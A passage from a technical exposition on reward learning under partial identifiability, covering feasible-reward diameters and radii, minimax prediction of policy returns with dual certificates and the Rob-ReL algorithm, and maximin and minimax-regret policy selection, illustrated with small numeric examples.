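Every reward on this segment makes action 1 or action 2 optimal, and the midpoint makes all three optimal. A planner that receives a feasible reward may therefore play action 1 or 2 when that action is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, and lose 1. If the observer gives it (0, 0, 1) instead, the planner plays action 3 and loses at most 0.5. This reward contradicts both measurements, but it guarantees that the planner plays the safe action, which no feasible reward can do.

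### The choice of distance

In the three-option example, four ways of comparing rewards give the following results.

| Distance or loss | Diameter | Radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest difference in any component | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Largest difference in any policy's return | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Planning loss | 0.8 | 0 |

The largest difference in any component suits an observer who wants to know the reward of each action separately. Euclidean distance combines the errors in all the components, so it grows with the number of components even when the error in each stays the same. This makes Euclidean distances hard to compare across problems of different sizes.

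The largest difference in any policy's return is a suitable distance between two rewards for an observer who will later have to score policies but doesn't yet know which ones. Lazzati and Metelli propose a similar distance for scoring single trajectories. With one state, the largest difference in return equals the largest difference in any component of the reward, because a policy can always play the same action. With several states, it can't be larger, since a return is a weighted average of rewards, but it can be much smaller.

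In the car example from the first section, two rewards can differ widely and still give every policy the same return. Suppose the rewards for braking early, braking late and sitting in the gravel are (0.5, 0, 0.6) in one case and (0.5, 0.9, 0.5) in the other. The second components differ by 0.9. But a driver who always brakes late spends 10 per cent of the discounted time braking late and 90 per cent in the gravel, so the return is 0.54 in both cases. The returns also match for every other policy, because the rewards differ only by potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start. An observer who cares only about returns should count these two rewards as the same.

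Planning loss is the regret that results from optimising the wrong reward. If the observer chooses the reward c and the true reward is r, the planning loss is the regret under r of a policy that is optimal for c. If c has several optimal policies, Lazzati and Metelli use the one that performs worst under r, since a planner might return any of them.

This loss isn't a metric, that is, a distance in the strict sense, and two actions are enough to show it.

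- **Different rewards can have a loss of zero.** The rewards (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) both make the first action optimal, so confusing them costs nothing.
- **The loss isn't symmetric.** Choosing (1, 0) when the truth is (0, 0.5) loses 0.5, but choosing (0, 0.5) when the truth is (1, 0) loses 1.
- **A detour can be shorter than the direct route.** Choosing (0, 1) when the truth is (1, 0) loses 1. Going through (0.5, 0) gives 0.5 for the first leg and 0 for the second.

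The proof that the radius is at least half the diameter used both symmetry and the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply here. Lazzati and Metelli show that the radius can be zero even when the diameter is as large as possible. In the two-action case, suppose the observer knows only that A is optimal, so any reward with a ≥ b is feasible. If the observer chooses (0.5, 0.5), the planner is indifferent and may pick B. If the true reward is (1, 0), this loses 1, the largest possible loss. But if the observer chooses any reward with a > b, the planner picks A, which is optimal under every feasible reward.

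This can happen without an exact tie if the expert is allowed even a small regret. If the expert who always picks A may fall short of the best return by up to 0.01, then (0.5, 0.51) is feasible, though its two values differ. A planner given this reward picks B and can lose 1, whereas picking A loses at most 0.01. Choosing a feasible reward arbitrarily can therefore make the worst-case loss a hundred times larger, and the observer can avoid this without giving anything up.

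The planning diameter of 0.8 in the three-option example comes from a tie. The reward (0.6, 0.6, 0) is the only feasible one under which action 2 is as good as action 1. A planner using that reward may play action 2, which loses 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the true reward is (1, 0.2, 0.4). Action 1 is optimal under every feasible reward, so the observer can choose (1, 0, 0) and lose nothing.

This makes the planning diameter very sensitive to the bounds. If the lower limit on policy A's return were 0.605 instead of 0.6, the tie would be infeasible and the planning diameter would fall from 0.8 to 0, while the largest difference in any component would fall only from 0.4 to 0.39. If the limit were 0.595, action 2 could be better than action 1 by up to 0.01, so the planning diameter would be 0.81 but the planning radius only 0.01. The radius is therefore the relevant measure for an observer who can choose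 among the feasible rewards, and the diameter for one who has to use whatever feasible reward an algorithm returns.

### Ambiguity before the data arrive

Each diameter so far describes the feasible set for one particular list of bounds. An observer may also want to know how ambiguous a kind of data will be before collecting it, for example before paying experts to demonstrate a task. Skalse and Abate define two quantities for this. A data source, such as an expert's optimal policy, divides all possible rewards into groups whose members produce the same data. Each group is the feasible set for an observer who sees those data. The upper diameter is the largest diameter of any group, and the lower diameter is the smallest.

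Their standard distance removes the parts of each reward that don't affect how policies rank, scales what is left to length 1, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the results, which gives a value between 0 and 1. In a problem with one state, removing these parts means subtracting the average reward. Under this distance, the three-option feasible set has a diameter of about 0.60, again between (0.6, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0.2, 0.4).

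Skalse and Abate apply these definitions to three common models of how an expert behaves. A Boltzmann-rational expert plays every action with some probability, which rises exponentially with the action's value. A maximum causal entropy expert maximises the return plus a bonus for unpredictability. In both models, the action probabilities depend on how much worse the inferior actions are. The upper and lower diameters are therefore zero, so anyone who knows the exact probabilities can recover the full ranking of policies.

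An optimal expert reveals less. The lower diameter is still zero, because if the expert shows that all actions are optimal in all states, every policy must be equally good. But the upper diameter is positive unless the problem has only one state and two actions. Skalse and Abate don't calculate it, but expect it to be quite large in most cases.

These results assume that the observer uses the reward in the environment where the expert acted. If the transition probabilities differ in even one state, both diameters reach their maximum of 1 for all three models. The same happens if the discount factor differs, as long as actions affect the next state in at least one state.

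A tiny change in the environment has such a large effect partly because Skalse and Abate let the reward also depend on the next state and place no limit on its size. One can then add a component to the reward that averages to zero under the old transition probabilities but not under the new ones. This component leaves the data unchanged, and if it is large enough, it dominates the ranking of policies in the new environment. With rewards confined to [0, 1], a small enough change in the transition probabilities can change the return of any policy only slightly. The loss from a small change is therefore much smaller than a diameter of 1 suggests, though it can be serious when the change is large.

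Skalse and Abate also warn that diameters do not fully describe the ambiguity. A data source that always leaves a smaller diameter than another may still fail to distinguish some pairs of rewards that the other distinguishes.

### Volume as an alternative

Another natural measure is volume. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines reward ambiguity as the volume of the feasible set. Its rewards are weighted sums of features, and it restricts the weight vector to a length of at most 1 so that the volume is finite.

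This measure has been used to compare different kinds of human feedback. In a small gridworld with five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set and emergency stops the largest. A demonstration implies that the expert's trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, whereas a comparison between two trajectories adds only one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set instead, because they can relate any two trajectories, including ones that start in different places.

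Volume can show progress that diameter misses, such as the effect of the bound on the second driver. If an observer considers all rewards equally likely at the start, the share of the volume that remains is the probability that a randomly drawn reward satisfies the bounds.

Volume can be a poor guide to the possible error, though. In the two-action example, the exact return of 0.6 leaves a line segment, which has zero area, yet b can still be anything from 0 to 1. The three-option feasible set has a volume of 0.008, the same as a cube with sides of 0.2, but it is long and thin, so its diameter is twice the cube's. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. Halving the range of every component halves the diameter, but with 20 components it divides the volume by about a million.

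Volume also does not measure whether the bounds exclude the rewards that matter for the task. Larian and colleagues chose feedback at random in a gridworld with lava and found that emergency stops led to lower regret in new environments than comparisons did, even though stops had left the largest feasible set in the other gridworld. They explain that people stop the agent just before it enters the lava, which is by far the most important part of the reward, while two random trajectories rarely differ in how often they touch lava. The two results come from different environments, so they do not test volume directly, but they suggest that which rewards a bound excludes can matter more than how much volume it removes.

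### Computing the size

Some of these quantities are much easier to compute than others. If the known bounds are return intervals, gap bounds or upper bounds on regret, solving two linear programs per component gives every component's range. If distance is measured as the largest difference in any component, the diameter is the widest range, the radius is half of that, and the midpoints of the ranges form a centre. For the 20 by 20 grid with five actions, this takes 4,000 linear programs, which can run in parallel.

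Two linear programs are also enough for the return of one given policy. The largest difference in return over all policies is harder to compute, because the policy and the two rewards are all unknown and the objective multiplies the occupancy measure by the difference between the rewards.

Euclidean diameter is hard to compute. *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) studies the problem of finding the longest vector in a polytope, a bounded set with flat sides, given a list of its half-spaces. If the polytope is symmetric around zero, its diameter is twice the length of that vector. The paper cites earlier proofs that the problem is NP-hard for Euclidean length, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even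 guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the true length.

The difference between the two distances comes from the shape of their unit balls. When distance is the largest difference in any component, the ball is a cube with two faces per dimension, so solving one linear program per face finds the maximum. The Euclidean ball is round and has no faces, so this method doesn't apply. The longest vector is always at a corner of the polytope, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension.

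A small dimension helps only to a limited extent. With n half-spaces in d dimensions, checking all the corners takes on the order of nᵈ steps. Knauer and colleagues show that no algorithm can substantially improve on the exponent d unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. They extend their results to the Euclidean diameter and radius.

If there is one state and the observer knows the reward of one action exactly, upper and lower bounds on the gaps between policies can describe any polytope, once it is scaled down to fit in the unit cube. So the Euclidean diameter of a feasible set is also NP-hard to compute.

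An observer can still bound the Euclidean diameter of the feasible set using the ranges of the components. The diameter is at least the width of the widest range and at most the square root of the sum of the squared widths. In the three-option example, the diameter equals the upper bound. On the grid with 2,000 state-action pairs, if all the ranges are equally wide, the upper bound is about 45 times the lower bound.

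## Predicting how another policy would perform

A racing company that has bounds on how well its professionals and test drivers perform may want to predict how a junior would score. It can compute the junior's occupancy measure d from how the junior drives, and each feasible reward r then gives a predicted score of d·r. Let m be the smallest of these predictions and M the largest. If the bounds keep the feasible set convex, the company can find m and M with two linear programs.

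The same method predicts the gap in performance between two policies if d₁ − d₂ replaces d. It also works for a new circuit, as long as the rewards stay the same and d describes how the junior would drive there.

### The best guess and its error

Suppose the observer guesses that the junior's return is x. The true return could be as low as m or as high as M, so the worst-case error is the larger of x − m and M − x. These two numbers add up to M − m, so the larger one is at least (M − m)/2. The midpoint (m + M)/2 makes them equal, so it is the best guess, and the minimax error is half the width of the interval.

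Lazzati and Metelli prove this for any quantity that has a smallest and a largest value on the feasible set, whether or not the set is convex. Convexity makes m and M easier to compute and ensures that every value between them is possible. Without convexity, the best guess can be a value that the observer knows to be wrong. In the earlier example of an expert who has made either one large mistake or three smaller ones, the unknown reward θ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 or between about −0.27 and −0.13. The best guess is about 0.27, which is in neither range, and its error is at most 0.53.

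Predicting the policy's performance from an arbitrary feasible reward can again double the worst-case error. The same factor of two appears in optimal recovery, the study of how to estimate an unknown function from a few of its values. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) explains that, in optimal recovery, any estimate that fits the data has at most twice the smallest possible worst-case error.

If the feasible set is convex, the average of a reward that gives m and one that gives M is also feasible, and it predicts the midpoint. But a different policy may need a different reward. In the three-option example, the best guesses for the three rewards are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Together they imply a return of 0.6 for policy A, while the best guess for A's return is 0.65, the midpoint of its known interval. An observer who wants the smallest guaranteed error on each question therefore has to answer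 each one separately, and the answers may be inconsistent.

### Weighted combinations of known bounds

A solver that reports M can also supply a short proof that no feasible reward gives a higher return. Take a new policy C in the three-option example that plays each action a third of the time. Its return is (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/3. Policy B plays actions 2 and 3 with equal probability, so C's return equals r₁/3 plus two thirds of B's return. Since r₁ is at most 1 and B's return is at most 0.3,

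C's return ≤ 1/3 + (2/3) × 0.3 ≈ 0.533.

For the lower limit, C's return equals two thirds of A's return plus r₃/3. A's return is at least 0.6 and r₃ is at least 0, so C's return is at least 0.4. The feasible reward (0.7, 0.5, 0) reaches this lower limit, and (1, 0.4, 0.2) reaches the upper limit. The best guess for C's return is therefore about 0.467, which is off by at most 0.067.

The general method is to give each known policy k a weight wₖ, positive or negative, and split the new occupancy measure into a weighted sum of the known ones and a remainder:

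d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + e.

The new return is then the same weighted sum of the known returns, plus e·r. For an upper bound, the observer uses the upper limit of each return with a positive weight and the lower limit of each return with a negative weight. In the remainder, they set the reward to 1 where e is positive and to 0 where it is negative. Any weights give a valid upper bound, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, the best weights give exactly M. The same reasoning with the limits swapped gives m, usually with different weights.

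Such a set of weights is called a dual certificate. Anyone can check it by adding up a few numbers, without trusting the solver. The weights also measure how much each bound affects the prediction. B's upper limit has a weight of two thirds in C's upper limit, so if a better measurement lowered B's upper limit by 0.03, C's would fall by 0.02.

Regret bounds fit the same scheme, but the certificate must also include a rival policy. If A's regret is at most 0.1, no rival policy has a higher return than A's return plus 0.1. With action 1 as the rival, r₁ is at most 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, the lower ceiling that the regret bound produced earlier.

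### A bound that uses only the widths

Before measuring anything, an observer may know how precise the measurements will be but not what they will show. This is enough to bound the width of the prediction. Let δₖ be the width of the interval for policy k, and let r and r′ be any two feasible rewards. For any weights, the two predictions differ by

d·(r − r′) = Σ wₖ dₖ·(r − r′) + e·(r − r′).

Both rewards satisfy the known bounds, so dₖ·(r − r′) is between −δₖ and δₖ. Each component of r − r′ is between −1 and 1, because rewards lie in [0, 1]. It follows that

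M − m ≤ min over w of [ Σ |wₖ| δₖ + ‖d − Σ wₖdₖ‖₁ ],

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The first term is the uncertainty inherited from the known policies, and the second is the price of whatever the new policy does that no combination of known policies reproduces.

In the toy car example, the second term can be zero. The driver who brakes at even odds has the same occupancy measure as one who randomly chooses a habit before the start, always braking late with probability 10/11 and always braking early with probability 1/11. The even-odds return is therefore 10/11 of the late driver's return plus 1/11 of the early driver's. If the intervals for those two returns each have width 0.1, the predicted interval does too, even though no driver who mixes the two habits has been observed.

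The three-option example gives less uniform results.

| Quantity to predict | Width from the formula | True interval | True width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r₁ − r₃ | 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Return of an even mixture of A and B | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Return of C | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.533 | 0.133 |
| r₂ | 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 |

The formula is exact for r₁ − r₃, the gap in return between always playing action 1 and always playing action 3. This gap equals twice A's return minus twice B's, with no remainder, so the weights are 2 and −2 and the width is 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4.

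For r₂, it gives no information. Putting weight 2 on B's return produces r₂ + r₃, and the extra r₃ adds 1 to the width. Putting weight on A's return brings in r₁ in the same way. The best weights are therefore zero, and the formula gives the width of the original range, 0 to 1.

The true width is only 0.4 because the two ends of the interval have different certificates. As in the original derivation of r₂'s range, the upper end follows from just B's upper limit and r₃ ≥ 0, and the lower end from just A's lower limit and r₁ ≤ 1. The formula, however, requires the same weights at both ends. If the observer used B's weights for the lower end too, they would get r₂ ≥ 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which is weaker than the limit of zero they started with.

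No formula based only on the widths and the occupancy measures could do better, though. If A and B both had returns between 0.45 and 0.55, the intervals would be as wide as before, but (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) would both be feasible, so r₂ could be anything from 0 to 1. More generally, if every interval is centred on 0.5, the feasible set is symmetric around the reward that is 0.5 everywhere, and the formula gives the exact width. In the original three-option example, the observer gains extra information because A's return is fairly high and B's fairly low, which puts the rewards near the edges of their range.

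*Pointwise optimal multivariate spline method for recovery of twice differentiable functions* (2022) uses Smolyak's lemma, a related result from optimal recovery, to estimate a function at a new point. By this lemma, if the set of possible functions is convex and symmetric, one of the best estimates is a fixed linear formula in the known values. Rewards in [0, 1] form such a set after subtracting 0.5 from each. So if the known returns are exact, an observer can choose the formula's weights before seeing the returns and still have the smallest possible error for the least favourable measurements.

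But this guarantee is weaker than the midpoint's. For r₂, always guessing 0.5 is one of the best fixed formulas. Suppose the returns of A and B are exactly 0.65 and 0.25. Then r₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the fixed guess can be off by 0.2, while the midpoint, 0.4, is off by at most 0.1. *Approximation of Functions* calls a method "instance optimal" if it is best for the data actually observed. The midpoint is instance optimal, and every instance-optimal method is also best in the worst case over all possible data.

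### Predicting regret

An observer may know only how far each demonstrator falls short of the best, and want a similar bound for someone new. The largest possible regret of a new policy is harder to find than its largest return, because the reward and the best rival are both unknown. Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound that avoids this search. If εₖ is the known limit on demonstrator k's regret, then under every feasible reward the new policy's regret is at most

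min over mixtures of [ Σ wₖεₖ + ‖d − Σ wₖdₖ‖₁ ],

where the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

The proof first bounds the regret of a mixture of the demonstrators. For a fixed reward, every policy's regret is measured against the same best return, so the mixture's regret is the weighted average of the demonstrators' regrets, which is at most the weighted average of their limits. The proof then moves from the mixture to the new policy, which changes the return by at most the L1 distance, since no reward exceeds 1. The weights must add up to one so that the best return appears exactly once, and they can't be negative because negative weights would require lower bounds on regret. The theorem is stated for the unknown optimal policy, as part of an argument about recovering its rewards, but the proof doesn't use optimality, so it works for any policy.

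The distance term can be halved when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two occupancy measures each add up to one, so the total amount by which one exceeds the other, over the entries where it is larger, is half the L1 distance. If the observer knows only that A's regret is at most 0.1, the original bound on C's regret is 0.767, and halving the distance term lowers it to 0.433. The true maximum is 0.4, under the reward (1, 0.8, 0). The rewards in Kim and colleagues' feasible set add up to one, so the largest single entry of Σ wₖdₖ − d can replace the distance term. In a problem with thousands of state-action pairs, this entry can be far smaller than the L1 distance.

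### How Rob-ReL works

So far the observer has known every occupancy measure exactly. Lazzati and Metelli designed their algorithm Rob-ReL for an observer who has to estimate them. Rob-ReL predicts the difference between the returns of two policies, given demonstrators with limited regret, comparisons between trajectories and comparisons between policies. Each episode lasts H steps and rewards aren't discounted, so returns range from 0 to H. The demonstrations and comparisons may come from environments with different dynamics, as long as the states, actions and number of steps are the same.

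The algorithm estimates each policy's occupancy measure by counting how often its recorded trajectories visit each state-action pair at each step. A regret bound also requires the best achievable return in the demonstrator's environment, which depends on the dynamics. The algorithm learns these dynamics with RF-Express, an existing method that explores without a reward and produces a model accurate enough for planning under any reward. It doesn't need a model of the dynamics for the comparisons or for the environment where the prediction is made, because those require only the occupancy measures.

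**Two saddle-point problems.** To find m, the algorithm combines the gap and the bounds into a single function, the Lagrangian:

L(r, λ) = (d₁ − d₂)·r + Σ λᵢ × (amount by which r exceeds bound i).

The amount by which r breaks a bound is negative if r satisfies the bound strictly. Each multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for breaking one bound and plays the same role as a weight in a dual certificate. For any fixed multipliers, the minimum of L over all rewards in [0, 1] is at most m, because the penalty terms are zero or negative when r is feasible. The multipliers that maximize this minimum make it equal to m.

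The algorithm starts with all rewards and multipliers at zero and alternates between updating the two. It finds the best policy in each demonstrator's environment under the current reward and moves the reward a small step in the direction that lowers L. It then raises the multiplier of every bound that the current reward breaks and lowers the others, but never below zero. After many steps, it averages the rewards it has visited and computes the gap under this average. A second run with the signs reversed gives M.

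The prediction is the midpoint of the two results, m and M, and half the distance between them is the estimated minimax error. An observer can also use m and M to check a guess x from any other method, since its worst-case error is the larger of x − m and M − x.

If the dynamics are known and the problem is small, an ordinary linear-programming solver can find m and M exactly. Rob-ReL's advantage is that it works from samples and comes with a guarantee on the result.

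Lazzati and Metelli say the method extends to other kinds of feedback that keep the problem convex. Return intervals qualify because each is a pair of linear inequalities. Lazzati and Metelli also mention demonstrations from policies whose return is within some t of the worst possible. Unlike a lower bound on regret, this use of bad behaviour keeps the feasible set convex.

### The strict-feasibility assumption and the guarantee

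The guarantee assumes that some reward r̄ satisfies every bound with a margin of at least ξ > 0, which limits how large the multipliers can be. Let λ be the optimal multipliers in the problem for m. Then L(r̄, λ) is at least m, since m is the minimum of L under those multipliers. L(r̄, λ) is also at most the gap under r̄ minus ξ times the sum of the multipliers. The gap and m both lie between −H and H, so the multipliers add up to at most 2H/ξ.

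Without such a limit, a tiny error in estimating a bound could change m or M greatly. The proof shows that, under this limit, estimation errors are magnified by a factor of at most 5H/ξ.

The assumption excludes some natural cases. No reward can give a policy negative regret, so a regret limit of zero leaves no margin. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the classical setting with an optimal expert, although the algorithm accepts a limit of zero as input. An exactly known return would also leave no margin, because it amounts to two opposite inequalities with the same bound.

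Under this assumption, Theorem 5.3 guarantees two things with probability at least 1 − δ. The error of the prediction is at most the true minimax error plus ε, and the reported minimax error is within ε of the true one. So the observer gets close to the best possible prediction and also learns how far to trust it. For S states and A actions, the number of trajectories needed from each policy is at most of the order of

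S A H⁵ log(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²),

ignoring further logarithmic factors. Learning a demonstrator's dynamics takes up to about S times as many. The number of optimisation steps is also polynomial in these quantities.

With 12 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and both ε and ξ equal to 0.1, the expression still comes to about a billion trajectories per policy, before constants and logarithms. This upper limit holds for every problem of that size, so a typical problem may need far fewer. But the theorem alone wouldn't justify much confidence in a prediction based on a few hundred trajectories.

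### An experiment on a three-lane road

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated three-lane road, where a lane may contain a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. A person called Alice values these at 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, and the algorithm isn't given the first three values. It has to predict how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left over five steps. A move to the right succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a move to the left 60 per cent. Under Alice's true reward, steering right is better by 0.39.

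The algorithm receives six randomly generated pieces of feedback that are consistent with her reward: one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories. After 1,200 steps, it finds that the gap is between −0.62 and 1.02. It predicts the midpoint, 0.2, which guarantees an error of at most 0.82. The actual error is 0.19. Using an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of up to 1.64.

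The interval includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback do not even establish which way of steering Alice prefers. The guaranteed error is more than twice the gap itself. A guess that she was indifferent would have been off by at most 1.02, which is not much worse. The midpoint is the best available prediction, but the width is probably more useful here, because it shows that the observer should not rely on the prediction without more feedback.

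The interval may be wide partly because the feedback was loose. The demonstrator's regret could be as high as 1, and three of the five comparisons had positive thresholds, which appear to let the preferred option be slightly worse than the other.

The experiment gives little evidence of how well Rob-ReL works in general. It covers one case with three unknown numbers, and the algorithm used the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment did not test the estimation step. The step size of 0.01 was also hundreds of times larger than the theorem prescribes for any accuracy. The interval is probably right, since a direct search over a grid of possible rewards gave similar extremes, but that search is practical only with very few unknowns. The conference version, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, also includes simulations meant to characterise the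 algorithm's behaviour.

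## Choosing a policy when the reward is only bounded

Besides predicting how a junior would score, a racing company may have to choose a driving policy for its own cars, knowing only that the true reward lies in the feasible set. If one policy is optimal under every feasible reward, the company can use it. Otherwise it needs a rule for choosing between policies that do well under different rewards.

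The maximin return rule picks the policy whose lowest return under any feasible reward is highest. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The average rule picks the policy with the highest average return over the feasible rewards.

### Applying the rules to the three-option example

In the original three-option example, action 1 is optimal under every feasible reward. Suppose now that the lower limit on policy A's return is 0.5 instead of 0.6. The conditions become

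1 ≤ r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1.4

0.4 ≤ r₂ + r₃ ≤ 0.6,

and the ranges widen to [0.4, 1] for r₁ and [0, 0.6] for both r₂ and r₃. Action 3 is still never the best, because r₁ exceeds r₃ by at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. But the reward (0.4, 0.6, 0) is now feasible, so action 2 can beat action 1 by up to 0.2.

Policy A, which plays actions 1 and 2 equally often, guarantees a return of 0.5. No policy can guarantee more, because the reward (0.5, 0.5, 0) is feasible and no policy earns more than 0.5 under it. Every other policy guarantees less, so the maximin return rule selects A. But if the true reward is (1, 0, 0.4), action 1 earns 1 while A earns 0.5, so A's regret can be as large as 0.5.

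Suppose a policy takes action 1 with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p. Its regret is 1 − p under (1, 0, 0.4) and 0.2p under (0.4, 0.6, 0). Raising p reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the worst-case regret is smallest when the two are equal. This gives p = 5/6 and a regret of at most 1/6.

The average rule uses the average rewards over the feasible set. If we weight each part of the set by its volume, the rewards average about 0.82, 0.33 and 0.18, so always playing action 1 has the highest average return. Its regret is at most 0.2.

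| Rule | Policy | Lowest return | Largest regret | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin return | Actions 1 and 2 equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Minimax regret | Action 1 with probability 5/6, otherwise action 2 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Average return | Always action 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Under the original bounds, the minimax regret and average rules both select action 1. The maximin return rule ranks action 1 and policy A equally because each guarantees a return of 0.6, even though action 1 is at least as good as A under every feasible reward.

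### Why randomising helps

Always playing action 1 can lose 0.2, and always playing action 2 can lose 1. Suppose a policy plays action 1 with probability 5/6 and action 2 with probability 1/6. Whatever the true reward is, only one of the two actions loses anything, so the expected loss is at most 5/6 × 0.2 or 1/6 × 1, depending on which action it is. Both equal 1/6, which is half the weighted average of the two losses.

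The 1/6 is an expected value. An observer who acts only once still has a one in six chance of losing 1 if the true reward is (1, 0, 0.4). Someone who cares about the single outcome may prefer action 1, which never loses more than 0.2. Randomising makes more sense when the observer acts many times and the losses average out.

The average rule never requires a randomised policy. A policy's average return over the feasible set equals its return under the average reward, and any single reward has a deterministic optimal policy.

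### Computing the maximin policy

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats the maximin return rule as a game in which the observer picks a policy and an adversary then picks the worst feasible reward. If the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, the order of play doesn't matter:

max over policies of [ min over feasible r of d·r ] = min over feasible r of [ max over policies of d·r ].

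The best guaranteed return therefore equals the lowest value of the best achievable return across the feasible set. In the loosened example, that value is 0.5, which occurs at the reward (0.5, 0.5, 0).

A single linear program computes the right-hand side. The value function v from the section on kinds of bounds gives one ceiling on the return of every policy, (1 − γ) × (expected v at the start), and the program minimises this ceiling over v and the feasible rewards together. The dual weights on the inequalities for v are the occupancy measure of a maximin policy. For return intervals, gap bounds and upper bounds on regret, the program is about the same size as the one that describes the feasible set.

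The best policy can depend on where the process starts. Grand-Clément gives an example with two one-step situations whose rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. In the first, the best action earns 1 − t. In the second, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 2t − 1. An observer who always starts in the second situation should choose the safe action, since the risky one might earn −1. If both starts are equally likely, the observer should choose the risky action half the time in the second situation, because its reward rises with t while the reward in the first situation falls. This raises the guaranteed average reward to 0.25, compared with 0 for always choosing the safe action.

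Seeing the rewards while acting can also help the observer. Suppose there is one state, and the reward is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Without feedback, the best guarantee is 0.5, from playing both actions equally often. An observer who sees the first reward knows which action is good from then on, and with γ = 0.9 this raises the guarantee to 0.95. But Grand-Clément shows that feedback doesn't help when the reward set is convex. A convex set containing these two rewards would also contain (0.5, 0.5), under which every policy earns 0.5. Feedback would still help an observer who minimizes worst-case regret, since no policy has regret under (0.5, 0.5). In this example, it would cut the worst-case regret from 0.5 to 0.05.

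### Learning cautious policies from experts

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies the maximin return rule to rewards inferred from demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights between −1 and 1, and each expert's regret is at most a known amount. The experts may have worked in different environments, as long as the features are the same.

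This approach differs from apprenticeship learning, which tries to do what the expert does. Suppose two rewards are feasible, and the expert earns 100 under one and 70 under the other, while the only alternative policy earns 90 under both. Apprenticeship learning picks the expert's policy, and the maximin return rule picks the alternative, which guarantees 90. The minimax regret rule mixes the two. Compared with the best policy for the true reward, the expert's policy can lose 20 and the alternative can lose 10, but following the expert's policy a third of the time and the alternative otherwise loses at most about 6.7 on average.

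Huang and colleagues prove that anyone who can find an optimal policy for a known reward in polynomial time can also find the maximin policy in polynomial time. The proof uses the ellipsoid method, which is slow in practice, so they also give an approximate algorithm that plays the game repeatedly. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the sum of the rewards chosen so far, plus random noise, and the adversary finds the worst feasible reward for the policies chosen so far, again with noise. After T rounds, the agent picks one of its T policies at random. The guarantee for this random choice falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The constant is large, so with five features the theorem ensures a shortfall below 0.1 with 90 per cent probability only after about ten million rounds, though actual runs may converge much sooner.

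In one experiment, an expert crosses a 10 by 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then has to cross a 50 by 50 grid that also contains a fifth type. The maximin policy favours the same terrain as the expert and avoids the fifth type completely. The expert's behaviour puts no bound on the weight of the fifth type, so in the worst case that terrain is very harmful, and the agent would avoid it even if it were the best on the map.

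More experts can make the agent less cautious. Huang and colleagues added a blue and a yellow block of unknown value to a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After seeing only an expert who avoided the blue block, the agent stayed in a narrow strip away from both blocks. After also seeing a second expert, who passed the yellow block freely, it moved over a wider range that included the yellow block.

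The maximin return rule can fail when the only bounds are upper bounds on regret. The zero reward satisfies all such bounds, so if rewards lie in [0, 1], every policy's guaranteed return is zero and the rule can't choose between policies. At least one bound has to imply a positive lower bound on some policy's return, as A's interval does in the three-option example.

### Minimising the worst-case regret

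Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), prefer regret because it counts a low return against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward. Under the maximin return rule, a reward that gives every policy a low return can determine the choice. Maximin is still reasonable for an observer who needs a certain minimum return, such as a team that loses its sponsor if it scores too few points.

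In the notation used so far, they compute

minimax regret = min over d of [ max over feasible r and rivals d′ of (d′·r − d·r) ].

The minimax regret criterion is credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it in 1954 without endorsing it. If the minimax regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any feasible reward.

For a fixed reward and rival, the regret is linear in d. There are far too many such pairs to list, so Regan and Boutilier generate them as needed. A master problem finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the pairs generated so far. A subproblem then finds the feasible reward and rival that maximise this policy's regret. If that regret is no larger than the master problem's value, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, they add the new pair to the master problem and repeat.

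The loosened example takes three rounds if the observer starts with action 1. The subproblem returns the reward (0.4, 0.6, 0), under which action 2 is better by 0.2. The master problem has only this pair, so it switches to action 2, with an apparent regret of zero. The subproblem then returns (1, 0, 0.4), under which action 1 is better by 1. With both pairs, the master problem returns the 5/6 mixture and a value of 1/6. The subproblem finds no reward with a larger regret, so the process stops.

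The master problem is an ordinary linear program, but the subproblem is hard. Regret is convex in the reward, so its maximum lies at a corner of the feasible set, which can have exponentially many corners. Regan and Boutilier solve the subproblem as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables, one for each state-action pair, encode the rival policy.

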